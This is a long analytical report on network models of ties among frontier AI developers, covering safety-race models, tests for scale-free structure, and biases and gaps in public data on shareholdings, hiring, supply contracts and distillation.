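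Suppose the leader's capability is 1.5 and the other numbers are as in the table. If the leader knows only its own capability, it chooses a safety of 0.75, and the risk of disaster is 25 percent. If it learns that its rival is at 0.6, its margin is 0.9 and the risk falls to 10 percent. But if the rival is at 1.2, the margin is 0.3 and the risk rises to 70 percent. Information can therefore make a particular race safer or more dangerous. On average, it does more harm than good here. Teams that know everybody's capability take large risks when they are close together, while teams that know only their own take large risks when both have low capability, which is less likely. When enmity and µ are both low, information can reduce the average risk instead. With both at 0.5, the risk is 78 percent if teams know only their own capability and 67 percent if they know everybody's.

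Armstrong and colleagues assume that the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, relax this in a model of two states. The probability that state i wins is

exp(m kᵢ) / (exp(m kᵢ) + exp(m kⱼ)),

where k is a state's capability minus its safety, and m is the "decisiveness" of the race. With a lead of 0.3, a state wins 65 percent of the time if m is 2 and 99.8 percent of the time if m is 20. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge only when decisiveness is high. In less decisive races it makes disaster less likely, because the benefit of discovering a wide gap outweighs the danger of discovering a narrow one.

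Emery-Xu and colleagues expect high decisiveness when a new technology is an iteration of an existing one, and low decisiveness when progress requires a search through many ideas. A race to train larger versions of known models would be closer to the first case, so the warning by Armstrong and colleagues may apply to it, but it would apply less to a race that depends on a new idea. Emery-Xu and colleagues also find that a race becomes more dangerous as the loser's safety matters more relative to the winner's. This matters for AI because developers that come second still release their systems.

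Both models vary what competitors know while holding their capabilities fixed, so they deal with position and leave out know-how. Adding know-how can change the answer. In the example, suppose the weaker team distils the leader's model and its capability rises from 0.6 to 1.2. If everyone's capability is public, the risk of disaster rises from 10 to 70 percent. If the leader knows only its own capability and doesn't suspect copying, the risk stays at 25 percent. In this model, copying is therefore more dangerous when the leader knows about it, at least until the leader finds a way to stop it.

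Leaked know-how also makes winning less valuable. Ball complained that open models reduce the commercial return on frontier models and so slow development. A smaller prize would do almost nothing to calm the short races of Han and colleagues, because the threshold for safe play, 1 − 1/(3s), doesn't depend on the size of the prize as long as the prize per round is much larger than the market income. With the values that Cimpeanu and colleagues simulate, half the prize per round would still be more than twelve times the market income.

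## Which network models fit the observed ties?

No single network model fits all the ties between frontier developers. Almost every pair of developers competes, and almost every pair outside China is linked by hiring. Shareholdings are sparse and run through a few large companies, while the alleged distillation ties link one group of developers to a separate group. There is no good evidence that any of these layers is scale-free, the kind of network in which Cimpeanu and colleagues found that hubs protect safe play. The wider AI labour market resembles a scale-free network in some ways, but twelve developers are too few for the same tests to work.

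### What each model predicts

| Model | What it predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Complete network | Every pair has a tie | Many pairs without one |
| Lattice | Every developer has the same small number of ties | Large differences in the number of ties |
| Scale-free | Numbers of ties follow a power law over a wide range | Another distribution that fits better |
| Clustered scale-free | The same, with many triangles around small developers and fewer around hubs | Clustering that is low everywhere, or as high around hubs |
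| Core–periphery | A dense centre, and outsiders with ties mainly to it | Gaps in the centre, or many ties between outsiders |
| Block model | The chance of a tie depends only on which groups the two developers belong to | Large differences between members of the same group |
| Multilayer network | Different kinds of tie form different patterns | Layers that all connect the same pairs |

The lattice is easy to rule out. It gives every developer the same number of ties, but Microsoft has shareholding ties to three other developers on the working list, while Meta, DeepSeek and ByteDance have none. Also, nothing about AI companies corresponds to a position on a grid.

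### Hiring in the wider AI labour market

Li and colleagues' hiring data cover enough firms to test the scale-free models properly. In their US network for 2022, two firms have a tie if at least one AI worker moved between them. Most of the 2,255 firms have few ties, but the best-connected firm has ties to 711 others, almost a third of the network.

A power law usually holds only above some minimum degree (number of partners), so the fitting procedure tests many thresholds and keeps the one that puts the curve closest to the data. Here that threshold was 34 partners. Above it, the share of firms with k partners is roughly proportional to 1/k^2.6. Only 159 firms are above the threshold, so the fit does not describe the other 93 percent of firms.

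*Rate equation approach for correlations in growing network models*, by Barrat and Pastor-Satorras, derives what the two growth models in the race simulations predict for such measurements.

| Feature | US AI hiring, 2022 | Barabási–Albert | Dorogovtsev–Mendes–Samukhin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponent of the power law | 2.60 | 3 | 3 |
| Slope of clustering against degree | −0.30 | 0 | −1 |
| Slope of neighbours' degree against degree | −0.41 | About 0 | About 0 |
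| Correlation between the degrees of partners | −0.166 | About 0 | About 0 |
| Attachment exponent | 1.046 | 1 | 1 |

The slopes are on logarithmic scales, so a slope of −0.30 means that clustering is about half as high around a firm with ten times as many partners. Clustering would be a tenth as high in the Dorogovtsev–Mendes–Samukhin model and unchanged in the Barabási–Albert model, so the labour market lies between the two. Neither model reproduces the other main pattern, that well-connected firms mostly have poorly connected partners.

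The exponent of 2.60 also differs from 3 by more than chance would explain if the firms were independent of each other (the standard error would be about 0.13). Part of the gap could come from bias in the fitting method. *Automatic Threshold Selection Leaves Finite-Degree Bias in Network Power-Law Fits* (Wang, 2026) shows that even a network grown by preferential attachment is not an exact power law at finite degrees. By Wang's formula, a true Barabási–Albert network fitted at this threshold would have an estimated exponent of about 2.96, so the bias would explain only about a tenth of the gap. The formula seems reliable, because it gives 2.90 for a threshold of 14, and *True scale-free networks hidden by finite size effects* (Serafino, Cimini and colleagues, 2019) reports 2.89 for a simulated network with that threshold.

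A growth model in which a node's chance of gaining a tie is proportional to its degree plus a constant fits better. With the constant chosen to give an exponent of 2.6, the equations of Barrat and Pastor-Satorras predict a slope of −0.40 for neighbours' degree, close to the observed −0.41. This match is not strong evidence for the model, because much of the decline follows from the size of the largest hub. The largest firm has 711 partners, but only 158 other firms have 34 partners or more, so at least 553 of its partners must have fewer. Any network with a hub that size would show some decline, however it grew.

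### Do firms with more hires attract more?

The attachment exponent measures how strongly past hires help a firm make new ones. At an exponent of 1, a firm with ten times as many past hires makes ten times as many new ones. At the US estimate of 1.046, it makes about 11 times as many, and at the Southeast Asian estimate of 1.239, about 17 times as many. The US exponent for non-AI labour is 0.965, slightly below proportional.

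Taken literally, these estimates conflict with a power law. In *Organization of Growing Random Networks*, Krapivsky and Redner show that growth of this kind produces a power law only if attachment is proportional to degree, at least for large degrees. If attachment grows more slowly than degree, hubs are rarer than a power law predicts, and if it grows faster, a single node eventually connects to nearly all the others. The 95 percent confidence interval for US AI hiring is 1.033 to 1.058, which excludes 1, the value for proportional attachment.

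The conflict is probably not serious, because detecting such a small excess might take far more than 2,255 firms. The two estimates also measure different things, since attachment depends on all of a firm's hires since 2010, whereas degree is its number of partners in a single year. More seriously, Li and colleagues did not separate the effect of past hires from that of a firm's own attractiveness. A company that recruits heavily every year because it pays well would look as if its earlier hires were attracting the later ones.

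An exponent also doesn't show how a network grew. In Krapivsky and Redner's simplest model, each newcomer brings one tie and the exponent is 3. If nodes with only one tie are made about half as attractive, the exponent falls to 2.6. They also get power laws from another rule, where a newcomer picks any node at random and sometimes connects to that node's first partner instead.

Node age is another way to test preferential attachment, which gives the oldest nodes the most ties. *Statistical Laws in Complex Systems* (2024) describes an early dispute over websites, where the hubs were not necessarily the oldest. Frontier AI has a similar exception in Anthropic, which is far younger than Amazon or Meta but has more ties than either in the supply-chain data of Cen and colleagues.

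### What it takes to establish a power law

Li and colleagues compared their power law with one alternative, a power law with an exponential cutoff, which makes very large hubs rarer. The cutoff did not significantly improve the fit (p = 0.26), but there was hardly any data to test it on, because it would take strong effect only at around 670 partners, close to the largest degree in the network.

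Failing to reject a power law is weak evidence for one. Six heads in ten tosses, for example, are consistent with both a fair coin and one that lands heads 70 percent of the time. In *Scale-free networks are rare*, Broido and Clauset (2019) therefore ran two kinds of test on each network. A goodness-of-fit test checks whether chance could explain the distance between the data and the fitted power law. A likelihood-ratio test then compares the power law with four other distributions. One of these is the log-normal, which can also have a long tail of hubs and in which the logarithm of the degree follows a bell curve.

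Broido and Clauset applied these tests to 928 sets of network data from biology, technology, transport and social life. Only 4 percent met the strictest standard for a scale-free network, and 49 percent met none of the standards. The log-normal fitted better than the power law in 48 percent of cases and worse in 12 percent, and the test could not separate them in the rest. The hiring network has more than 50 firms in its tail, the minimum for all but the weakest standards, and its exponent is between 2 and 3, as the strongest standards require. Without a comparison with the log-normal, though, we can't tell whether it would pass.

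Other researchers thought the tests too strict. Voitalov, van der Hoorn and colleagues (2018), in *Scale-Free Networks Well Done*, point out that even preferential attachment doesn't produce a pure power law. They accept any distribution whose tail approaches a power law as degrees grow without limit. By their criteria, 49 percent of the undirected networks they examined, all with more than 1,000 nodes, count as power laws. But no test can settle whether a finite network meets this looser definition, since a network that meets it can have any degree distribution up to some very large degree.

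Serafino and colleagues tested whether networks look the same at different sizes, as scale-free networks should. They drew random samples containing a quarter, a half and three quarters of each network's nodes and checked whether the degree distributions matched after rescaling. Many of the roughly 200 networks passed, but social networks often deviated markedly.

The fitted exponents are also less stable than they look. Wang shows that the exponent for one network of physics co-authors is about 4 or about 7, depending on which thresholds the fitting procedure can choose from.

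Holme (2019), in *Rare and everywhere*, attributes much of the dispute to two meanings of "scale-free", one a property of finite data and the other of a network that grows forever. Holme also agrees that whether a distribution has a heavy tail matters more than whether a power law fits it. The same is true for race models, because a safe hub's protection comes from having more ties than its neighbours, whether or not the whole network follows a power law. US AI hiring clearly has a heavy tail, but whether that tail is a power law remains open.

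### Why twelve developers are different

Even this weaker conclusion doesn't apply to frontier developers. Each can have at most eleven ties, but a power law with a long tail needs degrees that range over tens or hundreds. Broido and Clauset want at least 50 nodes in the tail, which is about four times the number of frontier developers. Samples like those Serafino and colleagues use would contain only three, six and nine developers.

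In their 2018 preprint, Broido and Clauset also discard any network with an average degree below 2 or above the square root of the number of nodes, because such networks are very unlikely to be scale-free. For twelve developers, the upper limit is about 3.5. The competition network is too dense, with an average of 5.2 even if no Chinese developer competes with one outside China. The networks of shareholdings (1.2) and Frontier Model Forum ties (1.7) are too sparse. Hiring ties among the seven developers outside China average at least 4.3, which is above the limit of 2.6 for a network of that size. The 12 distillation ties that US agencies allege would just pass, with an average of 2 across all twelve developers.

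A modeller who ignored these limits could easily get a misleading result. Nine developers have at least one direct shareholding tie to another. A geometric distribution, which has no heavy tail, makes their degrees about four times as likely as the best-fitting power law does, even though that power law's exponent of about 2.3 is well inside the range that researchers often treat as typical. Microsoft's three ties also don't make it a hub statistically, because seven ties scattered at random among the 66 pairs of developers would give at least one developer three or more ties about 76 percent of the time.

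Hubs also mean something different in the competition layer. Suppose every pair of developers competes, except that ByteDance doesn't compete with the seven developers outside China. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu then have the most rivals, with eleven each, while OpenAI and Anthropic have ten. One extra rival is too small a difference to make Zhipu a hub and OpenAI part of the periphery. A frontier hub would also be 8 percent of the population, compared with 0.1 percent in the simulations.

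### Cores and groups

A core–periphery model seems a natural choice for an industry with a few very large companies. To fit a simple version, a modeller draws an ideal pattern in which every pair that includes a core member has a tie and no other pair does, then scores it by its correlation with the real ties. With twelve developers there are only 4,094 ways to divide them into a core and a periphery, so a computer can try them all.

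Small networks can fit a core-periphery model well by chance. In a network of five firms where A competes with everyone and B also competes with C, the best core is A alone. The correlation with a perfect core-periphery pattern is 0.82, because only the tie between B and C breaks the pattern. But 30 of the 252 ways to place five ties among five firms (12 percent) fit just as well.

For direct shareholdings, the best-fitting core is Microsoft, Google and Alibaba, but the correlation between this core-periphery model and the observed ties is only 0.38. The main problem is that the three companies own no shares in each other, so the core has no internal ties. The network is better described as two groups, investors and the companies they own shares in.

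In a block model, each developer belongs to a group, and the chance of a tie between two developers depends only on their groups. If Microsoft, Google and Alibaba are grouped as owners and the other nine developers as possible investments, 7 of the 27 pairs between the groups have a tie, and none of the 39 pairs within them do. If the seven ties were placed at random, all of them would involve at least one of the three owners only about once in 380 tries.

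This assumes that the modeller chose the three in advance. But there are 220 possible trios, and the chance that at least one of them would cover all seven ties could be as high as 58 percent. The case for two groups therefore depends on an independent reason for dividing the companies that way. Companies that sell computing have a commercial incentive to invest in their customers, which is a fairly good reason.

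Distillation fits a block model even better. The alleged ties connect 12 of the 16 possible pairs between four Chinese developers and four US ones, and no pairs within either group. However, the list comes from US agencies that were looking for Chinese companies that copied US models. They would not have recorded a US developer that distilled another US developer's model, so the missing ties within each group are weak evidence for a block model.

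If no developer competed across China's border, a block model with one group inside China and one outside would also fit the competition layer perfectly, and a complete network would fit it badly. If 28 of the 35 cross-border pairs compete, as seems more likely, the two groups add little to a complete network. They become useful again once the model gives each tie a weight, because cross-border rivals probably compete for fewer of the same customers.

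### Models of how ties form

Exponential random graph models ask which features make ties more likely. They give each possible network a probability proportional to

exp(θ₁s₁ + θ₂s₂ + …),

where each s counts some feature, such as ties, triangles or ties between developers in the same country, and each θ is the weight on that feature. The weights translate into a chance for each pair. Suppose that the weight is −1.5 for any tie and 2 for a tie within a country, and that a tie gains another 0.3 for each triangle it completes. Two developers in the same country with one partner in common then have a total of 0.8, and so a 69 percent chance of a tie. Two in different countries with no common partner have an 18 percent chance.

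Such a model needs one fully observed network and a definite rule for what counts as a tie. Twelve developers form 66 pairs, which can make about 74 billion billion different networks, so software estimates the weights by simulation. Those 66 pairs are also the whole sample, so the data can support perhaps two or three weights.

The method would fail on several frontier layers. If all 31 pairs on the same side of the Chinese border compete, the best weight on being on the same side is infinite, because any finite weight leaves some chance of a missing tie. Direct shareholdings have no triangles, so the best weight on triangles is minus infinity. Even when the estimates are finite, models with a simple triangle count often put almost all the probability on networks that are nearly empty or nearly complete.

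Actor-based models instead use change over time, so they need data on the same network from at least two dates. Between those dates, developers in the model get the chance, one at a time, to add or drop a tie, and each tends to choose the change it values most. If the data also track behaviour, the model can help separate developers' tendency to choose partners like themselves from their tendency to become more like the partners they have. For a race model, it would be very useful to know whether careless developers hire from each other or make each other careless.

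Too few changes in ties among frontier developers have been recorded to fit these models. Shareholding ties may appear only once or twice a year, and one funding round can create several at once, which breaks the assumption that developers act one at a time. Hiring ties change more often, but nearly every pair of developers outside China already has one, so a model that records only whether a tie exists would miss most of the changes. Nobody publishes a yearly measure of how carefully each developer works. Both types of model would be more useful for the larger supplier network, or for hiring among a few hundred AI companies.

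### What older alliance networks suggest

Schilling and Phelps (2007) studied whether alliances helped 1,106 firms in 11 industries to innovate. Firms obtained more patents when their industry's network combined high clustering with short paths between firms. Cimpeanu and colleagues cite the study as evidence of uneven networks. It is useful evidence that the shape of a network matters, but it doesn't establish a power law.

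In *The Rise and Fall of R&D Networks* (2017), Tomasello, Napoletano and colleagues followed publicly announced research alliances in several manufacturing industries from 1986 to 2009. They found core–periphery structures, which helped to explain why a few firms had many more partners than the rest. An alliance network can therefore be uneven without being scale-free.

They also found that the alliance networks grew until the mid-1990s and then declined. A modeller who measured them at the peak and treated the result as permanent would have been wrong within a few years. AI networks could also decline, since many of today's deals depend on an investment boom. However, research alliances are a better guide to joint work between AI developers than to competition or supply.

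### Dense competition inside an uneven supply network

A multilayer model can combine these patterns. In the most plausible version, a nearly complete network of competitors depends on a much more uneven network of suppliers and investors. Anthropic and OpenAI compete with almost everyone on the list, but both rely on money from Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia. Nvidia also supplies chips to far more developers than any one investor funds.

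The supply network is clearly uneven. In Cen and colleagues' data, the top tenth of companies have 80 percent of the ties, compared with about 32 percent in a Barabási–Albert network. This comparison exaggerates the difference, because the dataset counts long relationships many times and covers well-known companies best. But the network includes thousands of organisations, which is enough to test properly for a power law once researchers remove the repeated entries.

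This picture needs two corrections. Google and Microsoft belong to both networks, since they compete with the developers they supply. The supply network also seems to have separate American and Chinese parts, because DeepSeek, Alibaba and ByteDance are grouped with Huawei in the same data. The strongest evidence against the picture would be that rivals rarely take customers from each other, or that each developer has its own suppliers. Customer data are too thin to rule out the first, but the leading US developers do share suppliers.

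A combined model is worth the extra complexity only if the layers differ, and it can be informative where they overlap. For example, three of the seven shareholding ties connect members of the Frontier Model Forum: Microsoft with OpenAI, Microsoft with Anthropic, and Google with Anthropic. Of the 792 ways to choose five members from twelve developers, 44 (6 percent) would include at least three shareholding ties. This is weak evidence that companies with financial ties also cooperate more, and the overlap could easily be a coincidence.

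| Layer | Best-supported description | Main evidence | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition for customers | Nearly complete, with very unequal weights | Up to 59 of 66 pairs probably share customers | Medium; cross-border rivalry is uncertain |
| Contest for capability | Complete among developers close enough to win | Mainly argument, with little measurement | Medium |
| Direct shareholdings | Sparse, with a few owners on one side | 7 of 66 pairs, all involving Google, Microsoft or Alibaba | High that it is sparse, medium for the two groups |
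| Suppliers and outside investors | A few suppliers, each with ties to many developers | Contracts, company filings and supply-chain data | High for US developers, low for Chinese ones |
| Hiring outside China | Nearly complete, with direction and unequal weights | Reported moves between at least 15 of 21 pairs | High for the ties, low for the weights |
| Hiring within China | Unknown | No published counts | None |
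| Joint work | One group of five, with little recorded outside it | Forum membership, joint papers and tests | High for membership, low for activity |
| Distillation | Two groups, with knowledge passing from US to Chinese developers | 12 alleged ties, some with support from Chinese papers | Medium for the direction, low for individual ties |
| Wider US hiring of AI staff | Heavy-tailed, with hubs mostly tied to small firms | 2,255 listed firms in 2022 | High for the heavy tail, low for a power law |

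## What do public data miss or distort?

Public records exaggerate the ties of famous companies and miss many private ties. Researchers can estimate how many ties are missing by comparing sources, but these estimates are usually too low. The largest gaps are in supply contracts and informal contact between staff. Regulators could use their existing powers to collect much of the missing data on supply contracts, but measuring informal contact would require confidential surveys.

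Errors matter more in a small network. Microsoft has direct shareholding ties to three other developers on the working list and Google to two, so one undisclosed Google stake in a third would give them the same number of ties.

### Which companies count as one

Google's shareholding tie to xAI exists only because xAI is now part of SpaceX. If a modeller treats xAI and SpaceX as separate companies, the tie runs from Google to SpaceX, which isn't on the list of twelve. The shareholding layer then has six ties instead of seven, Google's degree in that layer falls from two to one, and xAI has no ties there.

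Merging two nodes combines their partners, counting each shared partner once. Suppose DeepMind has ties to the rest of Google and to four other organisations. The rest of Google has ties to DeepMind and to seven others, three of which also have ties to DeepMind. As separate nodes, the two have degrees of 5 and 8. The merged node has a degree of 4 + 7 − 3 = 8, the same as the rest of Google had on its own. If the two had no partners in common, the merged node would have a degree of 11.

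If a dataset doesn't merge two companies after one buys the other, it records one company's dealings with itself as ties between separate companies. The social network X and xAI are among the most persistent pairs in the dataset by Cen and colleagues, although xAI bought X in March 2025. Leaving a node out altogether can distort the network even more. Kossinets's *Effects of missing data in social networks* gives an example with seven people in which removing one lowers the average number of ties per person by a quarter.

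The safest approach is to store each unit separately and record who owned it and when. A modeller can then merge xAI with SpaceX from February 2026 but not before, and check whether the results depend on that choice.

### Hubs that come from the search

Suppose ten companies form a ring, and each has ties only to the two next to it, so there are no hubs. A researcher who looks up all the ties of companies 1 and 6 finds four of the ten ties.

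| Companies | True degree | Degree found |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 6 | 2 | 2 |
| 2, 5, 7 and 10 | 2 | 1 |
| 3, 4, 8 and 9 | 2 | 0, so they are not on the map |

The two starting companies now look twice as well connected as any other, purely because the search began with them.

The same problem has affected maps of the internet, which researchers drew by sending data from one computer to many others and recording the routes. Achlioptas, Kempe and colleagues prove in *On the Bias of Traceroute Sampling* that such a map can show a power law even if every router has the same number of connections, because the routes reveal more of the connections near the starting point than of those further away.

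False ties can create hubs too. Blumenthal, Lucchetta and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of power law distributions in protein-protein interaction networks through study bias*, simulated laboratory tests on proteins with no real interactions. They gave each test a 1 in 1,700 chance of a false positive and tested some proteins much more often than others, as real laboratories do. The resulting map had hubs, and the distribution of ties per protein fitted a power law.

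False ties are probably a smaller problem in the supply-chain data than the starting list of companies. The hand check by Cen and colleagues found no false ties, though with only 46 traceable entries the true rate could be as high as about 6 percent. A search for either OpenAI or Meta could find a tie between them, but a tie between Moonshot and Zhipu, which weren't on the list, could be found only by accident.

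The search also collects at most 60 pages per company per month, however much news there is, so it probably misses more ties for a hub like OpenAI than for a company with less coverage. One could test how much the starting list affects the ranking by adding Moonshot to the list, which the program allows, and rerunning the search back to 2022. If Moonshot's degree rose several times over, the present ranking would reflect the design of the search more than the structure of the industry.

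Hubs found by a biased search may still be real. Flaxman and Vera (2007), in *Bias reduction in traceroute sampling*, corrected a map of the internet for this bias and still found a power law with a very similar exponent.

### Plans, endings and old news

News reports cover the start of a deal better than what happens to it afterward. In February 2026, Nvidia's chief executive said that the $100 billion investment in OpenAI the company had announced months earlier was "never a commitment". A dataset that had recorded the announcement as a completed deal would have been wrong by tens of billions of dollars. Cen and colleagues label planned deals as proposed, but they keep them in their main network and remove them only for some analyses. The label also describes a deal's status when the article came out, which may have changed since.

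The end of a contract gets less attention than its signing. Suppose developers sign ten supply contracts a year and each lasts two years. After five years they have signed 50, of which 20 are still running. If the press reports every signing but only half of the 30 endings, a map based on its reports will show 35 live contracts, 75 percent more than there are. Changes to a contract's terms can also go unnoticed. One entry in the supply-chain data lists Microsoft as having exclusive access to OpenAI's technology, while an April 2026 article in the same data describes the partnership as no longer exclusive.

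Old facts also reappear with new dates. An entry from July 2026 describes an investment in OpenAI by the Abu Dhabi firm MGX at a valuation of $300 billion. OpenAI's valuation was already $730 billion in February, so the investment must be older than the article. In April 2026 alone, 35 documents from 11 publishers described the partnership between Microsoft and OpenAI, and one repeated the familiar figure of $13 billion. Anyone who adds up such reports will count the same money many times. The raw data also contain most relations twice, because the program reads each page twice. A dataset for modelling needs one record per event, with separate dates for the event and the article.

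### Private ties and late records

Many contracts never reach the press. Outsiders learned the full size of Anthropic's computing commitments only when the company filed to go public. That filing offers a rare chance to measure how much the public data miss. A researcher could list every partner and contract in it and count how many were in the public data a month earlier. This would be better than a guess, though the result would apply only to Anthropic.

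Informal contact leaves even less of a record. If two researchers from rival labs discuss a training problem over dinner, no contract, article or citation will show it.

Job records are late and uneven. Suppose 60 percent of people update their online profile within a year of changing jobs and the rest do so a year later. Steady hiring will then always seem to have fallen by 40 percent in the latest year. A researcher who keeps old copies of the data can measure the delay and correct for it, though the delay may differ between countries.

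Language and borders add further gaps. Li and colleagues machine-translated job titles into English and counted a job as non-AI work if the translation failed. They also kept only moves between companies with headquarters in the same region. A move from DeepMind to Microsoft's London office therefore counts as one within the United States, while a move from Google to Siemens is excluded.

### How many ties are missing?

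Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, releasing them and seeing how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. This method, capture–recapture, also works for ties. Suppose one source lists 60 supply contracts, another lists 50, and 30 contracts appear in both. The second source found half of the contracts in the first, so it has probably found half of all contracts. Since it lists 50, the estimated total is

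60 × 50 / 30 = 100.

The two sources together list 80 different contracts, so about 20 are missing from both.

This assumes that every contract is equally likely to appear in a source, and that appearing in one source doesn't make it more likely to appear in the other. Both assumptions fail for news sources, which all cover famous contracts more often and copy each other's stories. Suppose there are really 200 contracts, 40 famous and 160 obscure.

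| Contracts | True number | First source | Second source | In both | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Famous | 40 | 36 | 30 | 27 | 40 |
| Obscure | 160 | 24 | 20 | 3 | 160 |
| All together | 200 | 60 | 50 | 30 | 100 |

The overlap consists mostly of famous deals, which makes both sources look more complete than they are, so the combined estimate is half the true number. Estimating each group separately gives the right answer only if the researcher can tell which deals are obscure. The separate estimates also depend on very small overlaps. If the sources shared two obscure deals instead of three, the estimate for obscure deals would be 240. Flaxman and Vera, who used the same method to estimate the number of connections at each point of the internet, discarded any estimate based on an overlap of two or fewer.

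Surveys of people have the same difficulty. *Analysis of a capture-recapture estimator for the size of populations* (2011) uses each person's number of contacts to correct for samples in which well-connected people are more likely to take part. *Estimating the observable population size from biased samples* (2016) treats unequal chances of capture as a sampling bias that leaves the cases hardest to capture underrepresented on every list. None of these methods can account for a contract that has no chance of appearing on any list.

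The estimate will instead be too high if one source covers mainly US deals and the other mainly Chinese ones, because few deals will appear in both.

### How likely is each tie?

Capture–recapture estimates how many ties are missing but not which ones. Newman (2017), in *Network structure from rich but noisy data*, gives every pair a probability of having a tie. The method uses three numbers: ρ, the share of all pairs that have a tie; α, the chance that one observation detects a real tie; and β, the chance that it shows a tie where none exists. If a researcher observes a pair N times and sees a tie E times, the probability that the tie is real is

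Q = ραᴱ(1 − α)ᴺ⁻ᴱ / [ραᴱ(1 − α)ᴺ⁻ᴱ + (1 − ρ)βᴱ(1 − β)ᴺ⁻ᴱ].

Nobody knows the three numbers in advance, so a program starts with guesses and calculates Q for every pair. It then uses the Q values to improve its guesses, and repeats both steps until the guesses stop changing.

Newman tried this on 96 students whose phones recorded when they were near each other on eight Wednesdays. On any one day, the phones missed 58 percent of real ties. They showed a false tie for fewer than 1 percent of unconnected pairs, but there were so many unconnected pairs that more than a fifth of the ties seen on a given day were false. The table applies the formula to these students and to an imaginary network with the same error rates but far more ties, about as dense as the hiring network among the seven developers outside China.

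| Days on which a pair met | Students (3% of pairs have ties) | Dense network (70% of pairs have ties) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Less than 0.1% | 3% |
| 1 | 7% | 83% |
| 2 | 93% | More than 99% |

A tie that is reported only once is probably a mistake if the network is sparse and probably real if it is dense. This matters for the supply-chain data, where most monthly ties are each based on one document. For example, one report of a job move between two US developers is believable, but one report of a secret shareholding needs confirmation.

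When the data show no tie between two companies, the method also accounts for whether anyone has looked for one. The probability of a tie stays at ρ if nobody has looked and falls if several searches have found nothing. Most pairs of Chinese developers with no recorded tie have probably never been checked.

Newman's formula assumes that observations are independent, so 35 articles based on one press release should count as one. Sources also differ in reliability. In a second example, Newman estimated separate error rates for each student in a school friendship survey, and found that about a third of the reported friendships probably didn't exist. *Estimating network structure from unreliable measurements* (2018) extends the approach to combine several kinds of measurement. For AI developers, news articles, company filings and job profiles could each have their own error rates. Twelve developers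 are too few to estimate so many rates reliably, so it would be better to estimate them on a larger set of AI companies first.

### How missing data change the measurements

The direction of the error depends on what is missing. If 20 percent of ties are missing at random, average degree falls by 20 percent. Clustering also falls by about 20 percent, because a triangle appears in the data only if all three of its ties do, while an open path between three companies needs only two.

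Data on joint projects often lose whole groups of ties at once. Kossinets simulated this with 16,726 physicists and their 22,016 papers, and measured how much could go missing before the result was wrong by more than 10 percent. The table adds rough equivalents for AI developers.

| What is missing | Equivalent among developers | Average degree | Clustering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers | Joint projects or funding rounds | Too low; tolerates 14% missing | Too high; tolerates 25% |
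| Authors | Developers | Too low; tolerates 10% | Hardly changes, even with 50% missing |
| Authors' answers to a survey | Developers that disclose nothing while their partners do | Too low; tolerates 30% | Too low; tolerates 35% |

Missing projects raise the estimate of clustering and missing answers lower it, so the two errors can partly cancel out. Fixing only one could make the estimate worse.

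In *Network sampling coverage II*, Smith, Moody and Morgan (2017) find that errors are larger when the missing nodes are central than when they are missing at random. Measures that give more weight to ties with well-connected partners become much less accurate, while closeness, which is based on how few steps separate a node from the others, stays largely accurate. News searches seldom miss the most famous companies, but they can easily miss an obscure supplier that several developers depend on.

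Salehzadeh-Yazdi and Hütt (2025), in *Assessing the impact of sampling bias on node centralities*, removed ties from artificial and biological networks in six ways. Rankings changed least when the missing ties belonged to poorly connected nodes, and most when ties were removed based on a trait unrelated to a node's position or along a path from one node to the next. Both of these last two patterns are likely in data on AI developers, since English-language searches overlook Chinese companies and journalists tend to follow a story from one company to its partners. Hsieh, Ko and colleagues (2018), in *Non-Randomly Sampled Networks*, also find that the bias depends on which groups are more likely to be missing. Ranking US developers by number of ties is therefore more reliable than ranking US and Chinese developers together.

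Dropping every developer with incomplete records is usually a mistake. *A Comparison Study of Tie Non-response Treatments in Social Networks Analysis* compared four ways of handling ties that were not missing at random, and dropping incomplete cases gave the most biased estimates of degree. Partners' reports can often fill the gaps. For example, OpenAI doesn't publish the accounts of a listed company, but its investors Microsoft, Amazon and SoftBank do.

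### Better records and the powers behind them

| Source | Legal basis | What it could add | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company filings | Securities law | Large shareholders, major contracts, supply risks | Unlisted companies and blacked-out terms |
| Merger reviews | Competition law | Documents on control and rivalry | Mostly confidential in the United States |
| Compulsory orders | Section 6(b) of the US FTC Act | Private contracts | Rare, and hard to enforce in China |
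| Model documentation | EU AI Act | Origins of training data, computing used | Little on ownership and nothing on hiring |
| Staff surveys | Consent | Informal contact between rivals | Low response and fear of employers |

Company filings have added the most so far, but disclosure rules have loopholes. US rules let a company black out contract terms that it keeps confidential and that aren't material to investors. A company must disclose when one customer provides at least 10 percent of its revenue, but accounting rules don't require it to name the customer. An investor with more than 5 percent of a listed company's voting shares must report its stake, but that rule doesn't cover non-voting shares, such as those Amazon and Google hold in Anthropic.

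US merger law has a similar gap, since buyers generally don't have to notify the authorities before they acquire non-voting shares. In 2024 and 2025, Britain's competition authority examined Microsoft's partnerships with OpenAI and Mistral, and Google's and Amazon's with Anthropic, and decided that none qualified for a merger investigation. Its published decisions are still useful evidence about control.

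The FTC's power is the strongest of the five, because it can order companies to hand over contracts without accusing them of anything. The law forbids it to publish trade secrets, so its 2025 report describes types of contract terms without printing the contracts. The study was also a snapshot, whereas a yearly order with the same questions would show which ties had changed. Answering again would be much less of a burden on the companies than preparing the first set of answers.

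Distillation is very hard to document, but the EU AI Act could help. Developers that offer general-purpose models in the EU must publish a summary of their training data, and the European Commission's template has a field for the models that generated any synthetic data. A company that broke a rival's terms of service by distilling its model has a reason to leave that model out, so a blank entry is weak evidence that no distillation took place.

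Surveys are the only practical way to measure informal contact, and the research on missing data suggests how to run them. They should not limit each person to three or five names, because Kossinets finds that such limits badly distort networks in which a few people have many contacts. Asking both sides about the same contact helps to catch errors and fill gaps. In the physics simulation, average degree stayed within 10 percent of the true figure when 70 percent of people answered, but this relied on respondents naming nonrespondents.

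### How much should developers disclose?

Supporters of disclosure can point out that Google and Amazon already see a good deal of Anthropic's business, so keeping these ties secret protects Anthropic less from its strongest competitors than from outside scrutiny. Regulators also need to know which companies depend on which others before a supplier fails or cuts off a customer.

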